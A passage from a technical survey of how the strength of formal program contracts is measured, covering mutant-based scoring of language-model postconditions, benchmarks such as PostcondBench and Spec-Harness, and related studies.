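| System | What it does | Contract bugs | What gave the first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | Solves logical satisfiability problems | 2 | Sanity checker |
| Eth2.0 | Describes the Ethereum 2.0 protocol formally | 1 | Sanity checker |
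| AWS Encryption SDK | Encrypts and decrypts data | 2 | Sanity checker |
| QBFT | Keeps blockchain nodes in agreement | 3 | Small proofs |
| Distributed Validator | Shares an Ethereum validator's duties among nodes | 1 | Altered contracts |
| daisy-nfsd | Serves files over a network | 1 | Altered contracts |

The bugs in the AWS library were in its top-level methods, `Encrypt` and `Decrypt`, whose outputs have many fields. The contracts restricted only some of those fields. Either method would have verified even if it returned a zero byte for every input.

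In QBFT, one error in the contract concealed others. The protocol must keep honest nodes in agreement even when an attacker controls some nodes, so the contract describes what the attacker may do. Nodes approve a block by signing it with "commit seals", and a block needs enough seals to become final. An attacker can copy a seal from a message but can't forge one.

The description let the attacker copy seals only from certain types of message. Goldweber and colleagues wrote a small proof in which the attacker receives a proposal carrying enough seals and reuses them in a message that announces a new block. A real attacker could do this, but Dafny proved that the contract ruled it out. The restriction weakened the protocol's proof in the same way as an overly strong precondition, because the proof covered fewer attacks.

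When Goldweber and colleagues lifted the restriction that stopped the attacker from reusing seals from a proposal, the proof that honest nodes stay in agreement failed. The description also let the attacker forge honest nodes' seals by putting seals it had never received into a proposal. The forged seals did no harm under the restriction, but without it, they constructed a run that broke the agreement. A function with a contract but no body had a related gap, which let even an honest node propose a block that already carried a full set of seals. The original proof had succeeded because the restriction on reusing seals cancelled out the other two errors.

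The warnings from altered contracts were less reliable. Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 contracts, including small examples with deliberate bugs. Of the 61 alterations that survived, they judged 13 to be false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from real systems, so about half the warnings on real software were false. But 11 of the 13 concerned QBFT's attacker, and some of those prompted a closer look at what the attacker could do.

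Most of the human effort went into understanding unfamiliar systems. The bug behind the sanity checker's one serious warning was obvious at once, and each of the four bugs behind milder warnings took less than an hour to find. The daisy-nfsd bug, which would have let some file operations always return an error, took one to two hours. Writing a full set of small proofs took a few hours for some systems and several days for QBFT and the Distributed Validator. Testing altered contracts on a cluster of 21 servers took minutes for daisy-nfsd and about three hours for the largest systems.

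### Bugs that ordinary contracts missed in Eiffel

Weak contracts can also conceal bugs in code that people are already using. Polikarpova and colleagues measured this on 21 classes from EiffelBase by testing two versions with identical code. One version had the library's ordinary contracts, and the other had much stronger postconditions and class invariants, which are conditions that every object of a class must satisfy between operations. They left nearly all the preconditions unchanged, because changing a precondition changes which failures count as the program's fault.

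A testing tool called AutoTest then called the routines at random and reported any contract violation. It tested each version of each class in 30 sessions of 80 minutes, using the same random seeds for both versions. The experiment ran nearly 87 million test cases in 1,680 hours of computing.

Testing found 48 real faults with the ordinary contracts and 103 with the strong ones. Of the 110 distinct faults, 41 appeared with both versions, 62 only with the strong contracts and seven only with the ordinary ones. Longer testing with the ordinary contracts would not have exposed any of the 62. Four of the seven disappeared because Polikarpova and colleagues had strengthened the preconditions of twelve tree routines, ruling out the inputs that caused the failures. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 faults as bugs to fix.

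One of these faults was in the equality test for sets, which EiffelBase had inherited from lists, so two sets with the same elements in a different order came out as unequal. The ordinary postcondition required only that equal sets have the same size and that equality be symmetric. Strong contracts also caught errors nearer their source. The routine `replace` could put a duplicate into a set, but under the ordinary contracts the failure appeared only later, when `remove` deleted one copy and left the other.

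Writing the strong contracts took about one person-month, plus a week of testing and correcting them. Polikarpova and colleagues calculate that this effort found about four faults per person-day. Their figure includes faults that the ordinary contracts also found, and counting only the 62 new ones gives about two and a half. The effort was still small compared with that of correctness proofs, which needed between 1.5 and 9 units of specification per unit of code in the projects they cite, against 0.46 here.

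In a smaller check, a student spent about 50 hours writing strong contracts for nine C# classes, and testing found nine faults, which the original developers never assessed. Both libraries consist of data structures, which are unusually easy to describe mathematically, so strong contracts could take longer to write for other software.

### Does a weak contract matter if the program is right?

A weak contract arguably does no harm while the program behaves well. Neither of the contract bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found made a server crash or return a wrong result. They point out that a verified component can violate its intended properties only if the program has a bug and the contract or the verifier has a matching bug that lets it through. They think the need for two bugs helps explain why they found no protocol bugs.

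The redundancy is less reassuring when the same people write the program and the contract, since they may overlook the same case in both. Goldweber and colleagues describe a case where it failed in practice. In January 2022, Notional Finance found a double-spending flaw in a verified "smart contract" (a program that runs on a blockchain) that was already in use. Part of its specification was vacuous, so the flawed program passed, and manual inspection had missed the problem. The Eiffel library had no proofs, but a proof against its ordinary contracts would not have exposed the 62 extra faults either.

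A weak contract matters even when the shipped program is correct, because later changes are checked against the same contract. If a programmer rewrites IronFleet's request handling for speed and accidentally stops removing duplicates, the program will still verify. Goldweber and colleagues argue that relying on developers to avoid such mistakes defeats the purpose of verification. The objection that the shipped program is already correct is therefore strongest for a program that nobody will modify.

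Weak contracts also affect callers. Dafny ignores the body of a called method, so a verified caller can't rely on behaviour that the contract omits. For example, IronFleet's servers count each request only once, but an application that needs this behaviour can't prove it from the contract. The failed proof at least reveals the gap. The programmer of an unverified caller gets no such warning, and may notice that repeated requests have no effect and come to depend on it. A later version of the library could then break the application while still passing verification.

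## Scoring postconditions against buggy programs

IronSpec and MutDafny need a verifier, but most programmers work in languages without one, such as Python and Java. They can still write a postcondition as an assertion, a line of code that reports an error when a condition is false, and check it by running tests. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, used assertions to measure how well language models turn a function's English description into a postcondition, a task they call nl2postcond. Later studies have adopted their scoring method, in which a good postcondition accepts a trusted program and rejects a collection of buggy ones.

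### Two measures

Each problem consists of an English description, a reference program r and a set T of test inputs. The language model never sees the tests. Running r on a test input gives the right output, so r and T together stand in for the intended behaviour. A postcondition Q passes if the reference program satisfies it on every test:

for every i in T, Q(i, r(i)) is true.

The postcondition `true` also passes, so a second measure is necessary. Let C be a collection of buggy programs, each of which gives a wrong output on at least one test. The score of Q is the share of these programs that violate Q on at least one test:

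score(Q) = |{c in C : Q(i, c(i)) is false for some i in T}| / |C|

Endres and colleagues score a postcondition by the fraction of buggy programs it rejects. They score only postconditions that accept every test, because the postcondition `false` rejects every buggy program and would otherwise get a perfect score.

For example, "m is at least as large as every element" is a weak contract for the maximum m of two numbers. On the test inputs (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), the correct outputs are 1, 2 and 1.

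| Buggy program | Its outputs | Tests it fails | Does the postcondition kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first element | 0, 2, 1 | First | Yes |
| Returns the second element | 1, 1, 1 | Second | Yes |
| Returns the smaller element | 0, 1, 1 | First and second | Yes |
| Returns the sum | 1, 3, 2 | Second and third | No |
| Always returns 2 | 2, 2, 2 | First and third | No |
| Returns the larger element plus one | 2, 3, 2 | All | No |

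The postcondition rejects three of the six buggy programs, so its score is 50%. It scored 99.9% earlier against all possible wrong programs because most of those return arbitrary outputs, at least one of which is too small. Programs that somebody might write are harder to reject, so the score depends on how realistic the buggy programs are.

### Sampling bugs from a language model

Endres and colleagues give two reasons for not making mutants in the usual way, by changing single operators. Such a mutant differs from the reference program in only one or two places, whereas a program with a real mistake may differ from it much more. A person may also write the program in a different style, with a different kind of loop or other library functions, and make a subtle error that no single change to the reference program would produce.

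They therefore asked GPT-3.5 to solve each problem 200 times and kept the solutions that failed at least one test. They call these natural mutants because the model had been told to write a correct program. Some problems yielded very few, so they also created artificial mutants by asking for another 200 solutions and telling the model to include an error.

They then removed duplicates so that one common mistake could not fill most of the collection. This left between 4 and 233 mutants per problem, with a median of 55. Because a rare mistake counts as much as a common one, the score doesn't estimate the chance of catching the next bug. For a problem with four mutants, each one accounts for 25 percentage points of the score.

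Under their formal definition, two mutants are distinct if their outputs differ on some test. In practice the researchers were stricter and kept only one mutant for each set of failed tests. In the example above, consider a program that adds one to the larger element only when the two elements differ. It fails the first and second tests, as does the program that returns the smaller element, so only one of these programs is kept. The weak postcondition kills the program that returns the smaller element but not the other, so the postcondition's score is 50% or 33%, depending on which program the researchers keep.

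### Full and simple postconditions

The main experiment used EvalPlus, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 775 tests each. Endres and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat, all from 2023 or earlier. One prompt asked for a postcondition that covers the whole function, and another asked for a simple one that covers some aspect of it. They gave each prompt with and without the reference program and collected ten answers each time, for a total of 40 postconditions per problem per model.

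| Prompt for GPT-4 | Reference program shown? | Postconditions that passed | Mean score, all mutants | Mean score, natural mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 63% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Full | Yes | 71% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Simple | No | 77% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Simple | Yes | 76% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Without the reference program, asking for simple postconditions instead of full ones raised the share that passed from 63% to 77% but lowered the mean score from 0.85 to 0.52. Which prompt is better depends on whether anyone can filter the results. Someone with a trusted program can ask for a full postcondition ten times and discard the failures. This produced a postcondition that killed every mutant for 62% of the problems, compared with 26% for the simple prompt. But people checking new code usually have no trusted program, so they can't tell which 37% of the full postconditions are wrong.

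One problem asks for a function that replaces each space in a text with an underscore, but replaces any run of more than two spaces with a single hyphen. One clause of GPT-4's full postcondition required that the result contain no two underscores in a row, which is over-restrictive because two spaces in a row should become two underscores. Another clause split the result at its words and required each remaining piece to be one of the permitted separators. Python counts an underscore as part of a word, so splitting "_Example_1" leaves only empty pieces, and the clause rejects an output that the problem description gives as correct. GPT-4's simple postcondition for the same problem required only that the result contain no spaces. That is true of every correct output, but a function that always returns an empty text also satisfies it.

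Showing GPT-4 and the other models the reference program did not significantly change how many postconditions passed. Scores rose by about five percentage points on average, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Endres and colleagues attribute the rise to postconditions that reimplement the reference program.

To see what the simple postconditions contained, they sorted 900 of GPT-4's by hand. The table gives five of their nine types.

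| Type | Example | Share of postconditions containing it | Natural mutants killed | All mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | The result is a whole number | 47% | 14% | 27% |
| Arithmetic bound | The result is at least 0 | 31% | 23% | 34% |
| Property of a collection | The result is longer than the input | 27% | 45% | 57% |
| Implication | If the text has no "A", the result is false | 13% | 58% | 64% |
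| Arithmetic equality | The first element is twice the input | 18% | 82% | 89% |

A third of the postconditions joined several conditions with "and", so the categories overlap. Still, the most common category, type checks, was also the weakest, because the function headers in EvalPlus include the expected types and buggy solutions seldom get them wrong. Equalities kill most mutants because they fix a value, whereas a bound or a type check allows many values.

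### Real bugs in Java projects

Endres and colleagues also tested postconditions on real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs from 17 Java projects. Each bug comes with a buggy and a fixed version, which differ only in the repair, and with tests that expose the bug. They could use 525 of the bugs, involving 840 functions. For each function, GPT-4 and StarChat each generated ten simple postconditions with access to the buggy code and ten without. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the fixed version satisfied it on every test and the buggy version violated it on at least one.

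The postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12%. GPT-4's postconditions caught 47 when it was given the buggy code and 35 when it was given only the comments and surrounding declarations. One bug was in a function that wraps text into lines. The function's comment gives the number of characters per line, but the code added padding that made the later lines too long. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition without the function's code, requiring that no line exceed the given width, and the buggy version violated it.

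The 12% figure is optimistic for someone looking for unknown bugs, because it counts a bug as caught if any of 40 postconditions per function caught it. Even in GPT-4's better setting, only 39% of its postconditions compiled and passed on the fixed version, and nearly half of those that compiled rejected correct behavior. A programmer without the fixed version would have to sort real warnings from false ones by hand.

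Postconditions of this kind also miss some bugs. TOGA, an earlier neural network that predicts what a test should expect, caught 42 of the usable bugs, but only five of them were among the 64. Most of the bugs TOGA caught involve an exception, an error that a program raises instead of returning a result, but the postconditions describe only what holds when a function returns normally.

The comparison also included Daikon, an older tool that runs a program many times and reports the conditions that held in every run. Endres and colleagues ran it on the buggy versions without the tests that expose the bugs. Daikon produced postconditions for 78 of the 101 bugs that TOGA or the language models had caught, and three of those bugs violated a Daikon postcondition. In two of the three cases, the postcondition was wrong.

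One of these was Math 95, a bug in a function that computes a starting value for a statistical search from a number d. The fixed version returns d / (d − 2) when d is greater than 2, and 1 otherwise. The buggy version always used the fraction, so for d = 1 it returned −1, which makes no sense as a starting value. Daikon's postcondition was that the result is close to 1.00002 or 1.5. These are the results for d = 100,000 and d = 6, so the tests Daikon ran on evidently used few other values of d. The postcondition rejects other correct results, such as 2 for d = 4 and 1.25 for d = 10.

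Daikon's postcondition still counted as catching the bug under the experiment's rules, because the fixed version satisfied it on every test and the buggy version didn't. Only a person reading the postcondition could see that it was over-restrictive.

A language model wrote a postcondition for the same function that requires the result to be at least 0. This is correct for every d and catches the negative results. It misses one failure, at d = 2, where the buggy version divides by zero and gets infinity in Java, which is at least 0.

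### PostcondBench

The EvalPlus problems are short and self-contained, and the models from 2023 are out of date. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, applied the same two measures to newer models and to code from real projects. Their benchmark has 420 functions, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source repositories.

The benchmark draws its functions from 941 repositories that could be run automatically, out of an initial 10,000 popular ones. Each function has a descriptive comment, some complexity and tests that execute at least 90% of its lines. Standard operator changes produced one set of mutants, and GPT-4o-mini produced another by rewriting a single line, such as a loop condition. The benchmark keeps only mutants that fail the project's tests, about 24 per function on average.

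Another model, GPT-5-mini, was then given the code and its mutants and drafted postconditions meant to accept the original and kill every mutant. Where it failed, two people with experience of formal specifications tried to write them. They dropped the functions where they failed too, so a perfect score is possible on every remaining function. GPT-5-mini wrote about two thirds of the reference postconditions, but the scoring uses only the tests and the mutants.

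Five models from 2025 wrote postconditions in icontract, a contract library for Python, and JML, a contract language for Java. An answer counts as complete only if it passes and kills every mutant, which is a stricter standard than a mean score. The first two result columns show how often a single attempt succeeded, and the last two show how often at least one of five did.

| Model | Passed | Killed every mutant | Passed, five attempts | Killed every mutant, five attempts |
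|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 39.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 22.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 20.4% | 6.4% |

The two best models again show a trade-off between passing and killing mutants. Claude's postconditions passed more often than GPT-5's, but among those that passed, a third of Claude's killed every mutant, compared with about half of GPT-5's.

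The figures average over three settings: the model saw only the code, only the comments, or both. GPT-5's postconditions killed every mutant 29.0% of the time when it saw only the code and 17.7% when it saw only the comments. The code shown is the correct version, so a model can do well by restating it. The comments-only figure is therefore the better guide for checking code that may be wrong.

Functions that rely on the rest of their repository were harder than self-contained ones. Across the models, the share of complete answers fell from 31.6% to 18.8% in Java and from 9.0% to 3.5% in Python. Results from EvalPlus, where every function is self-contained, are therefore likely to overstate a model's ability.

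Zhang and Zhai examined 50 failed answers from GPT-5 and Claude and found that the model had misused the contract language in 54% of them. For example, JML's `\old` operator gives the value an expression had before the function ran, and the models applied it to variables that didn't exist at that point. A short guide to the two languages raised GPT-5's pass rate from 52.0% to 76.7% when it saw both code and comments, and its share of complete answers from 29.8% to 40.0%. Much of the failure therefore came from unfamiliarity with the notation.

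In another 34% of the failures, the postcondition demanded something that neither the code nor the comment supports. For example, one function, according to its comment, removes repeated and trailing underscores from a name, but Claude's postcondition also banned leading underscores. This contract is over-restrictive in the same way as GPT-4's ban on double underscores in 2023.

They also examined 50 cases in which a postcondition passed but missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postcondition constrained the return value too weakly, and that value was often a plain number or text. For a function that computes the distance between two points, Claude's postcondition required a decimal number, at least zero, that equals zero exactly when the points coincide. Many quantities other than the distance also meet these conditions, so a mutant that started the sum of squares at one instead of zero for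 differing points survived. In another 16% of cases, the postcondition did not check a change that the function makes to an object.

### Tests in place of the intended behaviour

Both measures rely on the tests covering every input that matters. On EvalPlus, this worked fairly well for postconditions alone. Endres and colleagues read 900 of them and found that about 1% had passed only because the tests lacked a relevant input, in every case a negative number. EvalPlus extends the HumanEval benchmark with many more tests. With the original HumanEval tests, false passes would have inflated one of GPT-4's results by 7%.

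A verifier can find faults in postconditions that pass the tests. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, gave the nl2postcond prompt to newer models on the same problems. With GPT-5 Chat, 86.6% of the postconditions passed the tests. They then ran CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python assertion fails, for a minute on each postcondition. Only 13.0% passed this check.

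Most of the drop comes from inputs that the functions were not meant to handle. One problem asks for the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not prime. The generated postcondition requires the result to divide n and have no smaller factor other than 1. CrossHair reported a failure for n = 1, which the programmer had excluded. Richter and Wehrheim count a contract as wrong if it permits any input outside the reference precondition, but nl2postcond does not include a request for a precondition, so the 13.0% reflects the task more than the postconditions. When Richter and Wehrheim also requested a precondition, 81.1% of GPT-5 Chat's contracts passed.

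The prime-factor postcondition doesn't require the factor to be the largest, a fault separate from the one CrossHair reported. For n = 12 it accepts 2 as well as 3, and a program that always returns 1 also satisfies it. The pass measure can't reveal this fault, however many tests one adds, because the reference program satisfies the postcondition. The fault shows only when the postcondition is checked against a buggy program that returns a smaller factor.

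Tests can also be too strict. One function in PostcondBench returns the k points closest to a given point, in any order. A mutant returned the right points in a different order and failed the project's test, which required one particular order. To kill this mutant, a postcondition would have had to reject a correct answer. Zhang and Zhai found and removed two mutants like this while working by hand on functions for which GPT-5-mini had missed at least one mutant. Where GPT-5-mini killed every mutant, they adopted its postconditions, so they could have missed an over-restrictive one that agreed with an over-strict test. If such a mutant remains in the collection, a model loses credit for correctly allowing any order.

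### The choice of buggy programs

A score also depends on which bugs are in the collection. In every setting that Endres and colleagues tried, postconditions scored lower on natural mutants alone than on natural and artificial ones together. The gap was largest for weak postconditions. GPT-4's simple postconditions fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and its full ones only from 0.85 to 0.81. The mixed figure includes the natural mutants, so the gap between natural and artificial ones must be wider. Artificial mutants come from a model told to make an error, and such errors tend to be easy to notice.

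There is similar evidence from hardware. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed two versions of each of 42 chip designs, one with a bug that a language model had made while writing the design and one with a single changed operator. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the changed operator in nine of 504. The study tested reviewers reading code, not contracts rejecting it, and both counts are small, but the difference is in the same direction. It suggests that real bugs are harder to notice than changed operators because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right.

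Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, support the decision to sample mutants from language models. For 851 real Java bugs, they measured how often the tests that expose a bug also detect mutants of the same code. The rate was 76% for mutants from language models and 44% for mutants from fixed rules. Almost 70% of the mutants from Major, a widely used rule-based tool, differed from the original by a single edit. But the language models' mutants failed to compile more often, and more of them were duplicates or equivalent to the original program. Endres and colleagues avoid most of these problems by keeping only programs that fail a test.

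Each kind of mutant exposes some weak postconditions that the other misses. When Zhang and Zhai left out the mutants written by GPT-4o-mini, Claude's share of complete answers rose from 20.7% to 29.4% and GPT-5's from 25.5% to 30.9%, which closed most of the gap between them. So about three in ten of Claude's answers that killed every operator mutant missed at least one mutant from GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out only the operator mutants raised the shares to 22.9% for Claude and 27.7% for GPT-5.

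Zhang and Zhai also checked whether their results depend on the number of mutants. GPT-5's share of complete answers was 33.1% with a random tenth of the mutants, 26.2% with four fifths, and 25.5% with all of them. They conclude that the measure is stable. That holds for more mutants of the same kinds, but the experiment can't show how the results would change with bugs that neither method produces. Every mutant from GPT-4o-mini, for instance, alters one line, so none resembles the natural mutants on EvalPlus, where the model wrote the whole program from scratch.

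Some bugs can't be included in the collection. Zhang and Zhai dropped 87 of the 297 Python functions they considered and 24 of the 234 Java functions, many because the contract language couldn't express what the function does. Some produced their results one at a time, so checking a result would have used it up. Others ran several tasks at once or did their work by printing messages. High scores on the remaining functions are not evidence about the excluded ones.

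Using real bugs would answer many of these objections, but Zhang and Zhai point out that a repaired function usually comes with only one buggy version. Testing a postcondition against that version shows whether it catches that bug, but not how tightly it constrains the function. Researchers can also generate many wrong outputs easily without buggy programs by corrupting correct outputs directly, as in *Spec-Harness* (2026).

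## Testing contracts on correct and corrupted outputs

Corrupted outputs make it possible to test a contract without buggy programs. The tests in the previous section execute a postcondition as ordinary code, which is impossible when a contract places a condition on every integer or uses variables that exist only for the proof. A verifier can still determine, without running such a contract, whether it permits a particular output for a particular input. Goldweber and colleagues also used correct outputs to look for over-restrictive contracts, but they wrote each proof by hand.

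### Asking the verifier about one output

Lahiri calls this symbolic testing. The tester keeps the contract but replaces the method's body with a recorded input and an output for it. Here is a test for the shared-elements task, simplified to use lists instead of arrays:

```
method Shared(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
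{
  assume {:axiom} a == [3, 4, 5, 6] && b == [5, 7, 4, 10];
  r := [4, 5];
}
```

The `assume` line makes Dafny take the two input lists as given, and the last line returns a correct answer. Dafny verifies the method, so the contract accepts this output. The tester then corrupts the output by editing the last line. With `[6]`, verification fails because 6 is not in the second list. With `[4]` or `[5]`, it succeeds because neither postcondition requires the result to contain every shared element. Changing `==>` to `<==>` in the first postcondition adds that requirement.

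A contract must accept the correct output of every recorded test. A corrupted output counts as rejected if verification fails on it. Lahiri's tool makes up to five corrupted outputs per test by flipping a Boolean, adding or subtracting a number between 1 and 10, changing or adding a character in a string, or inserting or dropping a list element. The shared-elements contract, which GPT-4 wrote, rejected 60% of the corrupted outputs.

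Lahiri ran the tool on 64 Dafny contracts, many written by language models, from a collection whose creators had hand-labelled each one as wrong, weak or strong. With a few exceptions, contracts labelled strong rejected more than 66% of corrupted outputs and those labelled weak rejected less. At least three contracts labelled strong were in fact weak, including the one above. Another, for computing the largest difference between two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference.

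At least three contracts labelled strong also looked over-restrictive because they rejected wrong outputs that faulty tests listed as correct. The collection's creators had miscopied the tests from the original Python, and one test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. When a contract rejects a supposedly correct output, somebody has to check the test before loosening the contract.

### Scoring the precondition separately

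Lahiri's check covers only postconditions. *Spec-Harness* extends it to preconditions, for Java contracts written in JML. In one example, a method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for this method. The precondition requires the character to lie between "A" and "z" in the character table, and the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter produce some uppercase letter. The contract is over-restrictive because it excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly, and weak because it accepts "Q" as the result for "m". OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts the method with this contract.

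The two faults need opposite repairs, a looser precondition and a stricter postcondition. A single score can't show which one is needed, so Spec-Harness computes four. As before, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. T is a set of inputs with their correct outputs, T′ is the same inputs with corrupted outputs, V is the valid inputs in T, and N is a set of inputs on which the method fails, for example by raising an exception.

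output acceptance = |{(i, o) in T : P(i) implies Q(i, o)}| / |T|

output rejection = |{(i, o′) in T′ : P(i) and not Q(i, o′)}| / |T′|

input acceptance = |{i in V : P(i)}| / |V|

input rejection = |{i in N : not P(i)}| / |N|

The paper's own names for these are PostCorr, PostComp, PreCorr and PreComp.

When a precondition excludes an input, every output for that input counts as accepted, whether correct or corrupted. Both output measures therefore depend on the precondition.

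For example, the case-swapping method can be tested on the inputs "m", "M", "+" and "~". Replacing each correct output with the character just before it, and then with the one just after it, gives eight wrong outputs.

| Contract | Valid inputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Corrupted outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact postcondition, no precondition | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Result must be the same letter in the other case, no precondition | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
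| Same postcondition, input must be a letter | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| The language model's contract | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Precondition never true | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

The second contract forbids every output for "+" and "~", so the correct method can't meet it. The third contract adds a precondition that the input be a letter, the same easy repair used for ties in the maximum example. This raises output acceptance to 100%. Output rejection falls, and a low value usually indicates a weak postcondition, but this one is not weak. The real fault is that the precondition excludes valid characters, and only input acceptance reveals it. Input rejection is undefined because the method never fails on any character.

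To build the tests, the researchers ran the original Java method on generated inputs. If the method returned normally, they recorded the input and output as a correct pair. If it threw an exception or timed out, they recorded the input as invalid. They scored each contract on five correct pairs, with up to five corrupted outputs per pair. For a whole-number output, the corrupted outputs are zero and the values one and two above and below the correct output. Because the correct outputs come from the code, the scores measure how well a contract describes what the code does, which may differ from what its user wanted.

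### Defects in 14,934 verified contracts

The researchers applied these measures to 14,934 contracts that OpenJML had verified. The contracts covered methods from two benchmarks, SpecGenBench (120 methods) and FormalBench (662). Two older tools, Daikon and Houdini, generated some of the contracts. Houdini starts with many conditions built from templates and deletes those the verifier refutes. Six language models generated the rest, using three sets of prompts named SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench.

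Of the verified contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program. Some contracts had both faults, so the two groups together made up 25.7%, and the researchers gave them zero on every measure. Another 18.9% accepted every correct output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the corrupted ones. Only 35.6% scored at least 75% on both output measures.

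| Source of the contracts | Verified | No postcondition | At least 75% on both output measures, SpecGenBench | Same, FormalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 556 | 16.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Daikon | 193 | 21.2% | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| SpecGen prompts | 4,552 | 33.5% | 44.0% | 28.9% |
| AutoSpec prompts | 4,476 | 35.7% | 41.1% | 25.3% |
| FormalBench prompts | 5,159 | 2.6% | 64.4% | 42.1% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with AutoSpec's simplest prompt was the extreme case among the language models. OpenJML verified its output for 255 FormalBench methods, but in every case the output was just the original program with no contract.

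This collection should contain almost no over-restrictive postconditions. The verifier had already proved that the code meets each contract, and the right outputs come from the same code, so a verified contract should accept them all. Low output acceptance therefore comes mainly from the contracts that received zero by rule, or from limits of the tool, such as arithmetic that ignores overflow. Preconditions can still be over-restrictive, because the proof does not check whether they exclude valid inputs.

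Houdini removes only conditions that the verifier refutes, and the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of its verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. These contracts hold vacuously, which helps explain why Houdini had the highest verification rate of all the tools, 94% on SpecGenBench.

The researchers also tested the coding agents Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, using GPT-6.1 Sol. These agents can run a verifier and revise their work, but they received no feedback from Spec-Harness in the runs reported below. The figures are shares of 120 tasks per benchmark.

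| Agent and benchmark | Verified | Input acceptance at least 75% | Output rejection at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86% | 68% | 54% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88% | 72% | 65% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68% | 49% | 26% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74% | 50% | 33% |

Between 16% and 24% of tasks had a verified contract that scored below 75% on input acceptance. Some of these may have fallen short for other reasons, such as checks that the verifier couldn't decide, so these figures are an upper limit on how many tasks had over-narrow preconditions. They are still large, given that two human raters judged that 70% of a sample of 350 methods need no explicit precondition.

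When the agents could see their scores and revise, more of their contracts reached 75% on both output measures. Codex's share rose from 60% to 75% on SpecGenBench and from 25% to 41% on FormalBench, measured on tests it had not seen. Its input acceptance also improved, although the instructions set targets only for the output measures. Claude Code gained less, and the share of its contracts that verified on FormalBench fell from 68% to 45%, because stricter postconditions are harder to prove.

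The 75% threshold on the two output measures is a rough guide to quality. Two doctoral students in computer science rated 100 verified contracts without seeing the scores, and their overall judgement agreed with the threshold on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs. With five test inputs, a contract can exclude one and still reject 80% of corrupted outputs, so the 35.6% probably includes some contracts that are too narrow.

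### Failed proofs mistaken for bad contracts

A verifier may fail to prove that a contract accepts a correct output simply because the proof is too hard, and Lahiri found correct contracts for which this happened. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, the verifier may have to rule out every number from 2 to 96 as a divisor. For corrupted outputs, a failed proof counts in the contract's favour, so a proof that is too hard can make the contract seem stronger than it is. Lahiri considers this risk small, because the tool tests corrupted outputs only after the verifier has accepted all the correct ones, and the two proofs differ in a single value.

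Spec-Harness avoids both errors by also attempting the opposite proof, as IronSpec's testers do. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the check doesn't count. FormalBench instead alters the code and credits the contract whenever verification fails. On 55 contracts, only 27% of those credits came from a postcondition that rejected the altered program. The rest came from timeouts or other failures in the altered code. FormalBench's score can therefore be a poor guide to what is wrong with a contract, but on the same contracts it correlated better with human ratings of how much a contract rules out (0.72) than output rejection did (0.45).

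In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes of failure. Their framework, COINS, uses the 164 tasks of HumanEval and the proof assistant Rocq, which checks proofs written by a person or a language model. Each task has about 756 recorded pairs of an input and its correct output, and a model has three attempts per pair to prove that the contract accepts it. These proofs are much easier than those the CLEVER benchmark requires, which must show that two contracts are equivalent.

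Experts also wrote and reviewed a contract for every task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six models tested, proved that the contract accepts the first correct output for 124 of the 164 tasks. It proved acceptance of every correct output for only 50 tasks. It is unlikely that most of the other 114 contracts are wrong, so a failed proof in this test is weak evidence against a contract.

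| Model that wrote the contracts | Contracts that compile (of 164) | First right output proved | All right outputs proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

In the table, Gemini did all the proving. To measure the effect of the prover, Yang and colleagues started from a baseline in which each model wrote its own contracts and proofs, then replaced either the contracts or the prover. With human-written contracts, the share of tasks with every correct output proved rose by an average of 5.08 percentage points. With the models' own contracts but Gemini as the prover, it rose by 3.05 points. The second average includes Gemini, which gained nothing because it was already its own prover. Over the other five models, the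 average gains were 5.6 points with human-written contracts and 3.7 points with Gemini as the prover.

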